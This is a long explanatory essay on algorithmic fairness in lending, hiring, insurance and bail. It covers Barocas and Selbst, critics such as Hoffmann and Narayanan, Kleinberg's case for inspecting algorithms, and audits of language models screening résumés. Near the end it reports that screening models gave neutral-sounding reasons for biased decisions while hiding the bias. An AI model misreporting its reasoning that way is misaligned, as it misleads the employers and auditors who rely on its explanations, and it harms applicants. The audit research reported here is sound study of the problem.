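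The unexplained half came mainly from people who had never defaulted. A first default may be harder to predict for someone whose income is unstable. If so, a fuller record of past loans would not close the gap. Blattner and Nelson also tried adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit files often omit, but this didn't narrow the gap.

A noisy score can hurt reliable borrowers even if it isn't too low on average. Suppose a lender rates applicants on a scale where the average is 50 and approval requires 60. Two applicants score 70, but the second has a thinner credit file. A sensible lender trusts that score less and relies more on the average. If the lender gives the score three-quarters of the weight for the first applicant and a quarter for the second, its estimates are 65 and 55, so it approves the first and refuses the second.

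To estimate how many people this affects, Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending. To learn how borrowers near the cut-off perform, they used the fact that banks lend more freely just before regulators check whether they serve low-income areas. They estimated that the standard deviation of the random error in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. Making the scores equally precise would raise minority applicants' approval rate by eight percentage points and close about half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of that gain would come from no longer rejecting people whom a fully informed lender would approve.

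For low-income applicants, the approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also identify risky borrowers whom lenders had been approving by mistake. These figures are estimates from a model that holds everything else constant, and the researchers had to infer minority status from names and addresses. Still, the results are strong evidence that better algorithms alone won't fix the problem when the files contain too little data.

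A thin credit file can stay thin because someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one, so their next score is noisy too. Police, by contrast, learn more and more about the people they watch.

### Who pays for better data

Suppose the employer with 1,000 records needs only 100 workers. It can fill every job with credential holders, 80 percent of whom will be good, and spend nothing on tests. Testing everyone else would cost money and yield recruits of whom only 75 percent are good. The firm therefore does slightly better by continuing to miss the 40 good workers in group B, and those workers lose out. Barocas and Selbst objected to relying on companies' self-interest because a company may profit by leaving such errors in place. The calculation would change if the firm needed 600 workers, because there are only 470 credential holders.

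This is a problem for the view that the wrong is avoidable error, because avoiding the error costs money, and people who agree that it is an error may disagree about how much an employer should spend to correct it. Charging applicants for the test would put more of the burden on group B, since 80 percent of its members lack the credential, compared with half of group A.

Competition also gives each lender a reason to wait for another to lend first to someone with a thin credit file. The first lender bears the loss if that person defaults, but if the person repays, rival lenders can see the improved file and offer a better deal. This is an argument for sharing the cost of such loans among lenders or paying it from public funds.

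Collecting more detailed data also reduces people's privacy, and some people lose more than others. A borrower with little credit history might have to hand over bank statements and rent records to get a loan that someone with a long history gets without them. Other institutions may then want the same information. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, citing 404 Media, describes US Border Patrol units that analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a related Border Patrol program that uses licence-plate readers to flag "suspicious" driving patterns. People whom the police already watch closely have more to fear from another detailed file. In predictive policing, more records from heavily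 patrolled streets would not correct the bias, because the crimes missing from the data happened elsewhere.

Measuring an error often takes much less data than correcting it for each person. Lum and Isaac needed only a health survey to show how unrepresentative Oakland's drug records were. Similarly, an employer could test a small random sample of the people it would normally reject to learn how many good workers it misses in each group. But to identify which of the other applicants are good, the employer needs information about each of them. It could make the test voluntary, but once most capable applicants take it, employers will start to hold a refusal against the rest.

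## The view that the wrong is inequality, even when the model is accurate

Even if an employer's records cover both groups well, its labels are accurate, and its target variable is something the business needs, group B may get fewer jobs because fewer of its members have the quality the firm is looking for. Supporters of antisubordination object to that result too. They argue that past injustice often decided who has savings, a good education or a home near the workplace. An employer that selects accurately for these advantages makes the old disadvantage last longer, because the people it turns away miss out on wages that might have paid for them.

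### Commuting distance

Barocas and Selbst gave the EEOC the example of Evolv, a firm that helped employers with high staff turnover predict who would quit. One of its best predictors was the distance between an employee's home and workplace. Evolv left distance out because it can also reveal race, since many American cities are racially segregated. The news site Technical.ly, reporting on a talk by Barocas, wrote that Evolv had asked Xerox not to consider distance when hiring for its call centres, even though nothing else predicted tenure as well.

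Other companies did use distance. Evolv's own restraint may not have lasted, though the evidence is weak because it comes from one critical blog post. *From What Distance is Discrimination Acceptable?* (2013), a post about employment testing, quotes a 2012 Wall Street Journal article on the firm's caution and then complains that Evolv was promoting the finding to clients.

Suppose 200 people apply for 120 jobs, and those with a short commute are more likely to stay for two years, whichever group they belong to. The case is hard because commute length does help predict who will stay.

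| | Applicants | Would stay two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, short commute | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| Group A, long commute | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Group B, short commute | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Group B, long commute | 60 | 18 (30%) |

If the firm hires everyone with a short commute, it takes 80 people from group A and 40 from group B, and 84 of the 120 stay. If it ignores distance and has no other useful information about applicants, it can do no better than hiring at random, which would give it about 60 people from each group, and about 65 of the 120 would stay. Ignoring distance therefore moves about 20 jobs from group A to group B and leads to about 19 more early departures.

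Pope and Sydnor's repair, which removes the predictive power that a feature has only because it correlates with group membership, would change nothing here. A long bus ride wears people out whatever their race, and a long commute lowers the chance of staying by 40 points in both groups. A supporter of anticlassification could therefore let the firm use distance. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* describes an easier case, in which a bank looks at changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Those facts predict default only because they reveal who is divorced, and the law forbids refusing loans on the basis of marital status.

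### Why no threshold settles it

Barocas and Selbst found no obvious point at which a relevant feature becomes too closely tied to a group to use. In the example, the correlation between commute and group is about 0.4. A taste in music that has nothing to do with staying in the job could divide the groups in exactly the same way, 80 to 40, and so could a licence that the law requires for the work. Most people would forbid the use of musical taste but allow the use of the licence, so the correlation alone is not enough to decide whether to allow the use of the commute.

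Adding a second threshold, for relevance, does not help much, because someone still has to decide how much relevance makes up for how much correlation. In the example, the firm loses roughly one employee early for every job that moves to group B. A supporter of antisubordination may find that acceptable even if an employer with thin margins does not, and the records cannot settle the disagreement. A strict enough limit would also rule out perfectly accurate hiring. An employer who hired exactly the people who would stay would accept 62 percent of group A and 46 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.74, which fails the four-fifths rule.

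### When working conditions make the prediction true

Barocas and Selbst's other example is a model that correctly predicts that women will leave a job sooner than men. Suppose that 25 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women quit within two years, and that 20 of those 40 women quit because the firm changes their shifts at short notice and they cannot rearrange childcare. A model that ranks applicants by expected tenure will favour men, even without a column for sex, if other features reveal it. Later records will seem to confirm its predictions. But if the firm set its shifts a month ahead, only 20 women would leave, fewer than the men, and the same model would be wrong.

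Barocas and Selbst warned the EEOC that data mining treats people's performance as if it had nothing to do with their working conditions. Employers can change some of those conditions, for instance by offering more training or making the workplace friendlier to families. They added that a hostile workplace may make people perform worse, which would lower their recorded performance even when managers assess everyone honestly. Correcting those assessments would not help, since they are accurate.

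If the firm with the unpredictable shifts relies on the model, it might never employ enough women to learn how long they would stay under better conditions.

### Insurance that predicts too well

Accurate prediction raises a separate worry in insurance, which need not involve a protected group. Croll and others feared that an insurer would identify the one person in ten who was going to fall ill. A much weaker model can also break up a risk pool. Suppose 100 people are expected to have ten illnesses, each costing $10,000, so everyone pays $1,000. A rival insurer then learns to separate 50 people with a 2 percent risk from 50 with an 18 percent risk. It offers the lower-risk group a policy for $200 each and they leave, so the original insurer has to charge the others $1,800 each.

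A firm that predicts turnover well can avoid some wasted training, but an insurer that predicts illness well mostly changes who pays for treatment and leaves the total cost the same. Defenders of risk-based prices reply that such prices encourage people to be careful and that low-risk customers should not have to subsidise others. These arguments are more persuasive for reckless driving than for inherited disease.

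An insurer that wanted to keep high-risk and low-risk customers in one pool could not do it alone, because its low-risk customers would leave for the rival. The law would have to stop every insurer from using the prediction. It might also have to make everyone buy insurance, since people who know they are healthy could otherwise drop out. If most of the high-risk people came from group B, perhaps because of worse housing and medical care, supporters of antisubordination would have another reason to want such a law.

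### Who should bear the cost

Employers can object that they did not cause the inequality. This defense is reasonable for a call centre in a segregated city, but weaker for the firm whose own shift schedules drive women out.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) discusses a case more like the call centre. In 2016 Amazon used data to choose the neighbourhoods where it would offer free same-day delivery. It said it considered only cost and efficiency, but an investigation found that the service reached a share of white residents more than double the share of Black residents. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities. He also asks how far one company is responsible for remedying centuries of injustice, and thinks people should decide that through democratic politics rather than leave it to scholars with a formula. Barocas had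 warned in 2017 that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance when people noticed.

Supporters of antisubordination can argue, without blaming the employer, that anyone able to stop prolonging a disadvantage should do so. But this does not explain why some firms should bear a larger burden than others. A firm whose applicants all live nearby loses nothing by ignoring distance, while the firm in the example loses 19 employees. Public spending on transport would spread the burden more evenly.

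The people in group A who lose the 20 jobs also have a complaint. They did not segregate the city either, and some of them may be poor. One answer is that living near a call centre does not make anyone more deserving of a job. Hiring by distance also harms blameless people, including the 18 in group B who would have stayed despite a long commute. A shuttle bus, if somebody paid for it, might reduce the conflict by making long commutes easier.

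Accuracy can also be a form of fairness. On this view, an applicant who would stay has a better claim to the job than one who would leave, and the firm should try to tell them apart. If the firm used distance, it would reject 24 people who would have stayed and hire 36 who would not. Drawing names would be worse, rejecting about 43 who would have stayed and hiring about 55 who would not. This is a serious objection to ignoring distance. It is weaker in the women's case, because there an accurate model only predicts the effects of the firm's own shifts.

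### Beyond jobs and loans

These arguments all concern how to share out jobs, loans and insurance, which some critics think is too narrow a focus. Hoffmann (2019) argues in *Where fairness fails* that work on fair algorithms has inherited three limits from American thinking about discrimination.

One problem is the search for a culprit. Hoffmann draws on the legal scholar Alan Freeman, who complained in 1978 that courts looked for a blameworthy individual and a narrow chain of cause and effect, and did not address the surrounding social conditions. Engineers do something similar when they look for bad data or a bad algorithm. Hoffmann's example is unconscious bias training, which lets staff treat prejudice as something that came from outside and consider themselves free of it after a few seminars.

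Another is the habit of checking one characteristic at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that Black women were losing employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men when judging race discrimination and with white women when judging sex discrimination. Suppose a firm hires these shares of its applicants, with 100 people in each cell:

| | Women | Men |
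| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 20% | 60% |
| White | 60% | 40% |

A firm hires 40 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants, and also 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men. Both ratios are 0.8, so the firm passes the four-fifths rule for both race and sex while hiring Black women at a third of the rate for Black men or white women.

Some computer scientists have proposed auditing systems for discrimination against every combination of characteristics. Hoffmann considers that an improvement but not enough, because Crenshaw also wanted to know how institutions produce hierarchies among groups and who benefits from them. Equalising error rates between groups has a similar weakness, because a rich person who is wrongly flagged has more time and money to contest the error than a poor person does.

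The remaining limit is a preoccupation with rights, opportunities and resources. Google searches for "black girls" used to return explicit and degrading results. This was an injury even if nobody lost a job or a loan because of it, and neither an apology nor compensation would fully repair it.

Hoffmann's article gives little guidance to an employer deciding which features to use. The example of the Black women also partly supports formal methods, since an auditor needs a count to find the problem. But counting would not explain why the firm treated the women that way.

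### A fair score in an unfair court

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, criticised research on fair algorithms from inside the field. Selbst had co-written the 2016 essay with Barocas, and two of his 2019 co-authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped turn the four-fifths rule into a mathematical measure. Selbst and his colleagues argue that fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as a court or a workplace, and that attributing it to software alone is a category error. They describe five traps that result from this error. A score that helps judges decide whom to release before trial can illustrate all five.

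The designers of a risk score fall into the framing trap if they ignore how judges respond to it. Suppose the score recommends release for 60 percent of both Black and white defendants. If judges follow every recommendation to release white defendants but overrule one in six for Black defendants, the court releases 60 percent of white defendants and 50 percent of Black defendants. Something comparable happened in Kentucky, according to research that Narayanan quotes. A risk score there helped white defendants more than Black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties.

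Anyone who moves the score to a different setting faces the portability trap. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a pretrial tool whose developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. Some of the courts that adopted it had violent reoffending rates less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so the tool's cut-offs led them to detain too many people.

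Researchers fall into the formalism trap when they mistake a formula for the full meaning of fairness. For example, no measure based only on outcomes can distinguish an employer who illegally fires someone because of race from one who fires the same person for a lawful reason. Selbst and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat the four-fifths rule as the whole disparate-impact doctrine, since it covers only the first of the three steps in a case.

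Introducing the score may also change how the court behaves, which is called the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a number because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it. If a court uses such scores in sentencing, judges may give more weight to how dangerous someone is, because the score measures that, and less to rehabilitation or the other purposes of punishment.

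In the solutionism trap, a team that begins with a score may never ask whether the court needs one. If defendants miss hearings because they cannot get there, the court could help them attend instead of predicting who will fail to appear.

### The case against predicting at all

Barocas took this last doubt further with Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They use the term predictive optimization for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and then make a decision about that person. The term covers a model that predicts how long an applicant would stay in a job, but not one that copies a firm's past hiring decisions, because copying earlier judgments isn't predicting an event. It also excludes predictive policing when the police use it to choose places rather than people.

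Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight with serious consequences for people's lives. The table lists their seven objections with some of their examples.

| Objection | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because of a move to another city, so extra tutoring will not help |
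| The target does not match the real aim | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| The training data do not match the people whom the system will judge | The lender Upstart sees repayment only by people who got loans |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A two-feature formula did about as well as COMPAS, a criminal risk tool with 137 features |
| Technical repairs leave the causes of group disparities in place | A college could do more by reaching out to high schools than by adjusting its admissions scores |
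| People cannot effectively challenge mistakes | Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | Applicants fill their résumés with keywords from the job description |

Wang and colleagues conclude from this that predictive optimization is illegitimate until its developers show otherwise. At present, the people a system judges usually have to prove that it does harm. Wang and colleagues would shift the burden of proof to developers, with more demanding standards where the stakes are high or people have no alternative. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday would have much less to prove than a court.

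The objections are good questions to ask of any such system, but the survey does not establish how often they are serious enough to rule one out. Wang and colleagues drew the objections partly from past controversies and chose well-documented cases, so the objections would be expected to fit the cases. Much of their evidence is also indirect. For Velogica, which scores life-insurance applicants, they had only partial or circumstantial evidence for all seven objections. The accuracy figures predate 2023, and newer models may do better, but a better model would not necessarily give people a way to appeal and could not reliably predict an impulsive crime.

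They suggest several alternatives, none of them easy. An institution could expand what it offers so that it turns fewer people away. Or it could hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which is roughly what the call centre would do if it ignored distance. They think a lottery would be less suitable for bail, where equal treatment matters more. An institution could also return to simple published categories, such as income below a certain level, though well-organised groups may lobby to have their own category included.

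### A bandage for a bandage

Narayanan finished his essay in August 2025, and it appeared in a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI. He judges that about a decade of research and campaigning on algorithmic fairness has prevented few of the harms. He does credit the movement with some successes, such as Amazon scrapping a gender-biased résumé screener and British police changing a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer areas.

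His main example of failure is automated hiring. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product can identify good workers. In one test, journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a job candidate, and a video-analysis tool gave the same interview a much higher score. Such a tool might treat every group equally badly and still pass a bias audit. Employers use these tools mainly to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in retail and call centres. The indignity therefore falls mostly on poorer applicants, which an audit that compares groups within a single system would miss.

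Narayanan regards the tools as a bandage on a broken hiring process, which makes the fairness repair "a bandage for a bandage". He admits he cannot tell whether such repairs delay deeper reform or merely fail to bring it about, because that is hard to test.

### How defenders of formal methods answer

Jon Kleinberg and other economists and computer scientists had argued that many policy decisions need only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know if it will rain, and carrying one does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem like the umbrella example. A higher bail amount can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, and a higher interest rate can make a borrower more likely to default.

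A more modest defense is that a measure can expose a problem without defining fairness. Narayanan himself, with Barocas and Hardt, accepts that unequal error rates are a meaningful warning sign, but not that equalising them is a goal in itself. Selbst and colleagues also see a use for mathematics, but they recommend that researchers include at least one social element in their models, such as the judge who reads the score.

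Formal work has since moved in that direction. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) set out how to design systems around the effects of a decision instead of a prediction alone. Suppose one student has an 80 percent chance of dropping out, but is about to move away, so advice would lower it only to 78 percent. Another has a 50 percent chance, which tutoring would lower to 20 percent. A college that ranks students by risk would help the first, although helping the second would reduce the risk by 15 times as much. The paper's co-authors include Barocas, Narayanan, Kapoor, Wang and Venkatasubramanian, so several of the critics are now working on the formal alternative. To use this approach, the college has to learn how much its help changes outcomes, which may require experiments and years of waiting for results.

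Quantitative evidence can also support the more radical critics. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded in 2022 that no existing risk tool could identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them.

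Narayanan also points to work by Juan Carlos Perdomo and others, some of it from 2025, on whether a welfare agency should spend its money on better predictions or on helping more people. Suppose an agency has $100,000 for grants of $1,000, and a model to find the neediest applicants costs $20,000. With the model, the agency can make 80 grants, and if 75 percent go to people in serious need, it reaches 60 of them. Without the model, it can make 100 grants, and if 65 percent go to people in serious need, it reaches 65. The model would be worth buying if it raised the share to 85 percent, because the agency would then reach 68.

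## The view that algorithms are a remedy for human discrimination

Some defenders of data mining think its critics forget that if an employer stops using a model to rank applicants, a person, usually a manager, has to choose among them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that discrimination should be easier to prove, and so to prevent, when a model makes the decision. They built on Barocas and Selbst's account of how bias gets into a model. Barocas and Selbst also saw data mining as a possible gain for civil rights.

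### Questioning a manager and questioning a model

Suppose a woman sues a firm that turned her down for a sales job. The manager replies that he picked the people who seemed like good workers. He may be lying, or he may not know why he chose them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite decades of psychology experiments in which people misreported the reasons for their own behaviour, and an eye-tracking study in which recruiters spent an average of six seconds on each résumé. Nobody can test whether her sex affected the decision by putting a man's name on her application, because the manager cannot decide again as if for the first time.

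Kleinberg and colleagues point out that "the algorithm" is two programs, a screener and a trainer. The screener takes an applicant's features and returns a score. The trainer produces the screener from past records, after people have chosen the records, the target variable and the features. Training is mechanical after that, so any discrimination has to come from those choices or from tampering with the training.

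The investigator can test the screener by changing one feature to see whether the score changes, or by running the whole pool of applicants through it and comparing the results across groups. To test the trainer, the investigator can repeat the training with the firm's data. If the new screener is much more accurate than the firm's, the firm may have sabotaged its own. The investigator can also give the trainer invented records in which Black applicants are the better workers. If the resulting screener still prefers white applicants, somebody has probably hidden something in the trainer's code.

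A written target also makes excuses easier to check. A firm might say that it trained its model to predict punctuality because it values punctuality most. That will be hard to believe if it has never considered punctuality in annual reviews or promotions.

A model trained on human decisions can also reveal bias in them. If a firm trains a model on its managers' past choices and the model recommends mostly men, the managers may have favored men. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend retraining such a model on a better measure of performance. They thought this more helpful than dropping the model and going back to the managers, as press accounts suggested Amazon had done with its résumé screener. Narayanan, by contrast, counts Amazon's decision as one of the fairness movement's successes.

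### Dividing up a disparity

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed how to divide a gap in scores among its sources. For any measure v, let D(v) be its average in group A minus its average in group B. Let f be applicants' true productivity, g the target variable, h the best possible prediction of g from the recorded features, and t the score that the trained model actually gives. Then

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

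The terms on the right cancel until only D(t) is left, so the equation is always true. Suppose a firm trains a model on supervisors' ratings, with every measure on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Measure | Gap between groups | Added at this step | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True productivity (f) | 4 | 4 | Real difference between the groups |
| Supervisors' ratings (g) | 10 | 6 | Choice of target |
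| Best prediction from the recorded features (h) | 13 | 3 | Choice of features |
| The model's scores (t) | 15 | 2 | Training |

A step can also reverse a gap between groups. In the earlier example of the employer that recorded only a credential, the share of good workers was 6 points higher in group B, but a model trained on the credential alone would score group B about 17 points lower on average.

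The method can help identify which choice did the most damage, but it requires knowing the true difference in productivity, which nobody does. If the firm had a record of true productivity, it would have trained the model on that. The firm can observe a 10-point gap in its employees' ratings, but it cannot tell whether 4 of those points or all 10 reflect a real difference. The equation also treats a real difference as something outside the firm's model, even if the firm's own working conditions caused it.

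### How employers treat matched applications

There is good evidence that people discriminate when hiring. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Employers contacted about 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days, but the rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black names than for white names.

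The gap varied widely among firms. Kline and colleagues estimated that the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and they identified 23 companies that were very likely discriminating. Men and women received the same number of contacts on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

Some of these companies probably used screening software, so their decisions were not purely human. But the racial gap varied little among the outside vendors that ran the firms' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues thought software was unlikely to explain the differences between firms. Firms that contacted applicants from a central office had much smaller gaps, which suggests that employers can reduce discrimination by reorganising staff as well as by buying a model.

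### The bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the most influential comparison of people with a model, used five years of New York City cases in which a judge had to decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. Under New York law, judges are supposed to base this decision on the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from age, current charge and criminal record.

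The researchers could not know whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. They relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The records show which of the 90 came to court. The model picks the ten riskiest of the 90 to jail as well, which leaves 80 people with known outcomes. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the 80 the strict judge released, the model has chosen better than the strict judge.

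In one simulation, following the model cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without raising crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, though the researchers also found reductions in other categories, including violent crime. Estimating the reduction in jailing takes more guesswork, because it involves releasing people whom judges had detained.

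The researchers found that these gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities. Black and Hispanic defendants account for nearly 90 percent of jail stays in the city, so they would benefit most from a smaller jail population. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues called this a "disparate benefit" in their 2019 paper. The benefit is large, but if the jail population shrank by the same proportion for every group, its racial make-up would stay the same.

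The simulation also assumes that judges do what the model recommends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which strengthens the case for following the model. But a recommendation also changes judges' behaviour apart from any information it contains. Using a natural experiment, Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a recommendation if a defendant later committed a violent crime.

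### Language models in the recruiter's place

Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind models trained for a single task. Employers can now give résumés to a general-purpose language model that wasn't trained on their own records. An auditor can still change the name on a résumé and run the model again, and several teams have done so.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed Kline and colleagues' design to test 14 models. They built 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings, identical except for a Black or white name, and asked each model to decide on a phone interview with only a "yes" or "no". They ran a similar test for gender. The table gives the gap in "yes" answers, in percentage points, for six of the models.

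| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12, favouring white names | 1.92, favouring men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80, favouring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favouring Black names | 2.12, favouring women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67, favouring Black names | 0.18, favouring women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37, favouring Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

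The oldest model's gap was very close to the employers' gap of 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues describe the model as worse than the employers, but they compare it with 1.6 points for the same experiment. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts, after initial training, to make models behave well first overcorrected the old bias and then came closer to neutrality. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it. They also consider a preference for Black names unacceptable, since a screener should treat people equally whatever their race.

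A model can have a small average racial gap and still make many decisions that depend on a name. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, the largest racial gap in the study, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent of the total. By the study's figures, the Black applicant won in about 2,180 of those pairs and the white applicant in about 1,460. Losing an interview because of a name harms an applicant even if other decisions favour applicants of the same race.

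### Whether realistic instructions change the result

Gao and colleagues used one short prompt throughout. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, varied the prompt and found much larger gaps. They gave résumés to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, always instructing them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias with a simple prompt. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

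The limit of 10 percent may have this effect because a small bias only changes the outcome for candidates near the cut-off. Suppose a model scores résumés out of 100 and adds two points for certain names. If it accepts everyone above 20 and nearly everyone scores more than 50, the bonus changes almost nothing. If it accepts only those above 80, the bonus decides whether someone who would otherwise have scored 79 is accepted. This does not explain why a description of company culture should matter, and Karvonen and Marks found that combinations of details could change the bias unpredictably.

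Other audits have found gaps that favour men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for men and women in six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. All five models gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, both when playing an ordinary recruiter and when playing a senior expert. When GPT-4o-mini played the ordinary recruiter, the difference averaged $899.

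Those versions differed in more than the name. A man might be described as a "technical lead" and a woman as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", so part of the gap reflects these descriptions. When the researchers gave both sexes the same descriptions for 300 of the résumés, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four in the role of a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

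These audits can all be correct. Selecting people for interviews and suggesting salaries are different tasks, so a model may be more likely to select a woman for an interview and still suggest a lower salary for her. Results also depend on the age of the model. Keita and colleagues included GPT-3.5, an older model that also favoured men in Gao and colleagues' test. Combining groups can also hide differences. Keita and colleagues review a study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men.

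The wording of the job advertisement can also affect the scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek. Advertisements that stressed assertive qualities lowered women's scores, while wording about cooperation partly reversed the effect. Wording that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered non-white candidates' scores much more. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that every comparison goes the same way, the effect was 0.31 for gender and between 0.65 and 0.76 for race. But the models' input explicitly stated each candidate's group, and the researchers identified those labels as the main cause. The results may therefore not apply well to ordinary résumés, which rarely state race.

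### Whether the models pick good applicants

A model that picked applicants at random would treat both groups equally but be useless to the employer. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, therefore tested whether models recognise the better applicant. They started from 186 real job descriptions and had language models write a résumé with every required qualification. They then removed some of those qualifications to make a weaker version, and added some that the employer preferred to make a stronger one. This method avoids relying on recruiters' ratings, which may be prejudiced, to decide which applicant is better.

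Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better résumé in 96 percent of the pairs, but many of the nine models scored below 95 percent, and they did worse when the two résumés were more alike. The test is also fairly easy, since the better applicant has everything the other has and more, while real applicants usually have different strengths. When two résumés were equally good, the models often picked one instead of identifying them as equal. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models favoured Black and female candidates. Castleman and colleagues did not give recruiters the same test, so their results don't show whether Claude Sonnet 4 is better than a person.

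### What inspection requires

The audits partly support Kleinberg and colleagues. No researcher could ask a manager to judge 24,024 matched pairs without the manager noticing the test. But a language model's results depend so heavily on the prompt that an employer can learn little about its behavior under one set of instructions from an audit under another.

Outsiders can also inspect much less of a language model than Kleinberg and colleagues wanted. They can query a model used for screening, but they rarely have its training data and cannot afford to repeat the training. They cannot rely on the model's written explanations either. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions without revealing the bias, much as a manager might.

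Even with a simpler model, the firm has to keep its data and let investigators see them. Kleinberg and colleagues thought the law should require this, and warned that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They compared the burden to that of a rule adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, which made firms record every transaction in a $400 trillion market. Many vendors have reason to resist because secrecy protects the value of their product. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites 2020 findings that hiring software vendors' claims to have reduced bias often do not match any defensible definition of fairness.

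Full access would not reveal how rejected people would have performed. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a manager who feels threatened by capable women and hires only those who interviewed badly. If the firm keeps no record of the interviews, a model trained on its employees will underrate women in general, and an investigator who repeats the training will get the same wrong answer. The bail researchers could partly avoid this problem because different judges received similar cases. An employer could likewise assign applications at random to strict and lenient recruiters, but many firms have too few recruiters for that.

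### The same rejection everywhere

A shared model can harm some people more than a collection of biased managers would. Suppose ten employers each reject one in five suitable applicants by mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of a single firm would not reveal the difference.

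Managers' mistakes are also related to some extent, since many people share the same prejudices. But Kline and colleagues found large differences in discrimination among companies, so a Black applicant can improve the odds by applying to less biased ones. That becomes harder if most companies buy the same software. Gao and colleagues report that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday, which faces a class action alleging discrimination.

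Firms that share a model may still give it different instructions and set different cut-offs, so their rejections would overlap less. Karvonen and Marks found that wording has large effects, however, which suggests that some of this variation would be arbitrary. An advantage of a shared model is that the vendor could repair it for every employer at once, while retraining every manager in the country would be impossible.

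### A comparison that could decide the matter

None of these hiring studies gave the same applications to recruiters and models. An employer could do this by copying real applications and changing only the name. Recruiters would judge some of them without the model's score and others with it. The model would judge all of them under the employer's usual instructions. The employer would then hire a random sample of the real applicants, including some whom the recruiters or the model had rejected, and measure their work without relying on managers' ratings.

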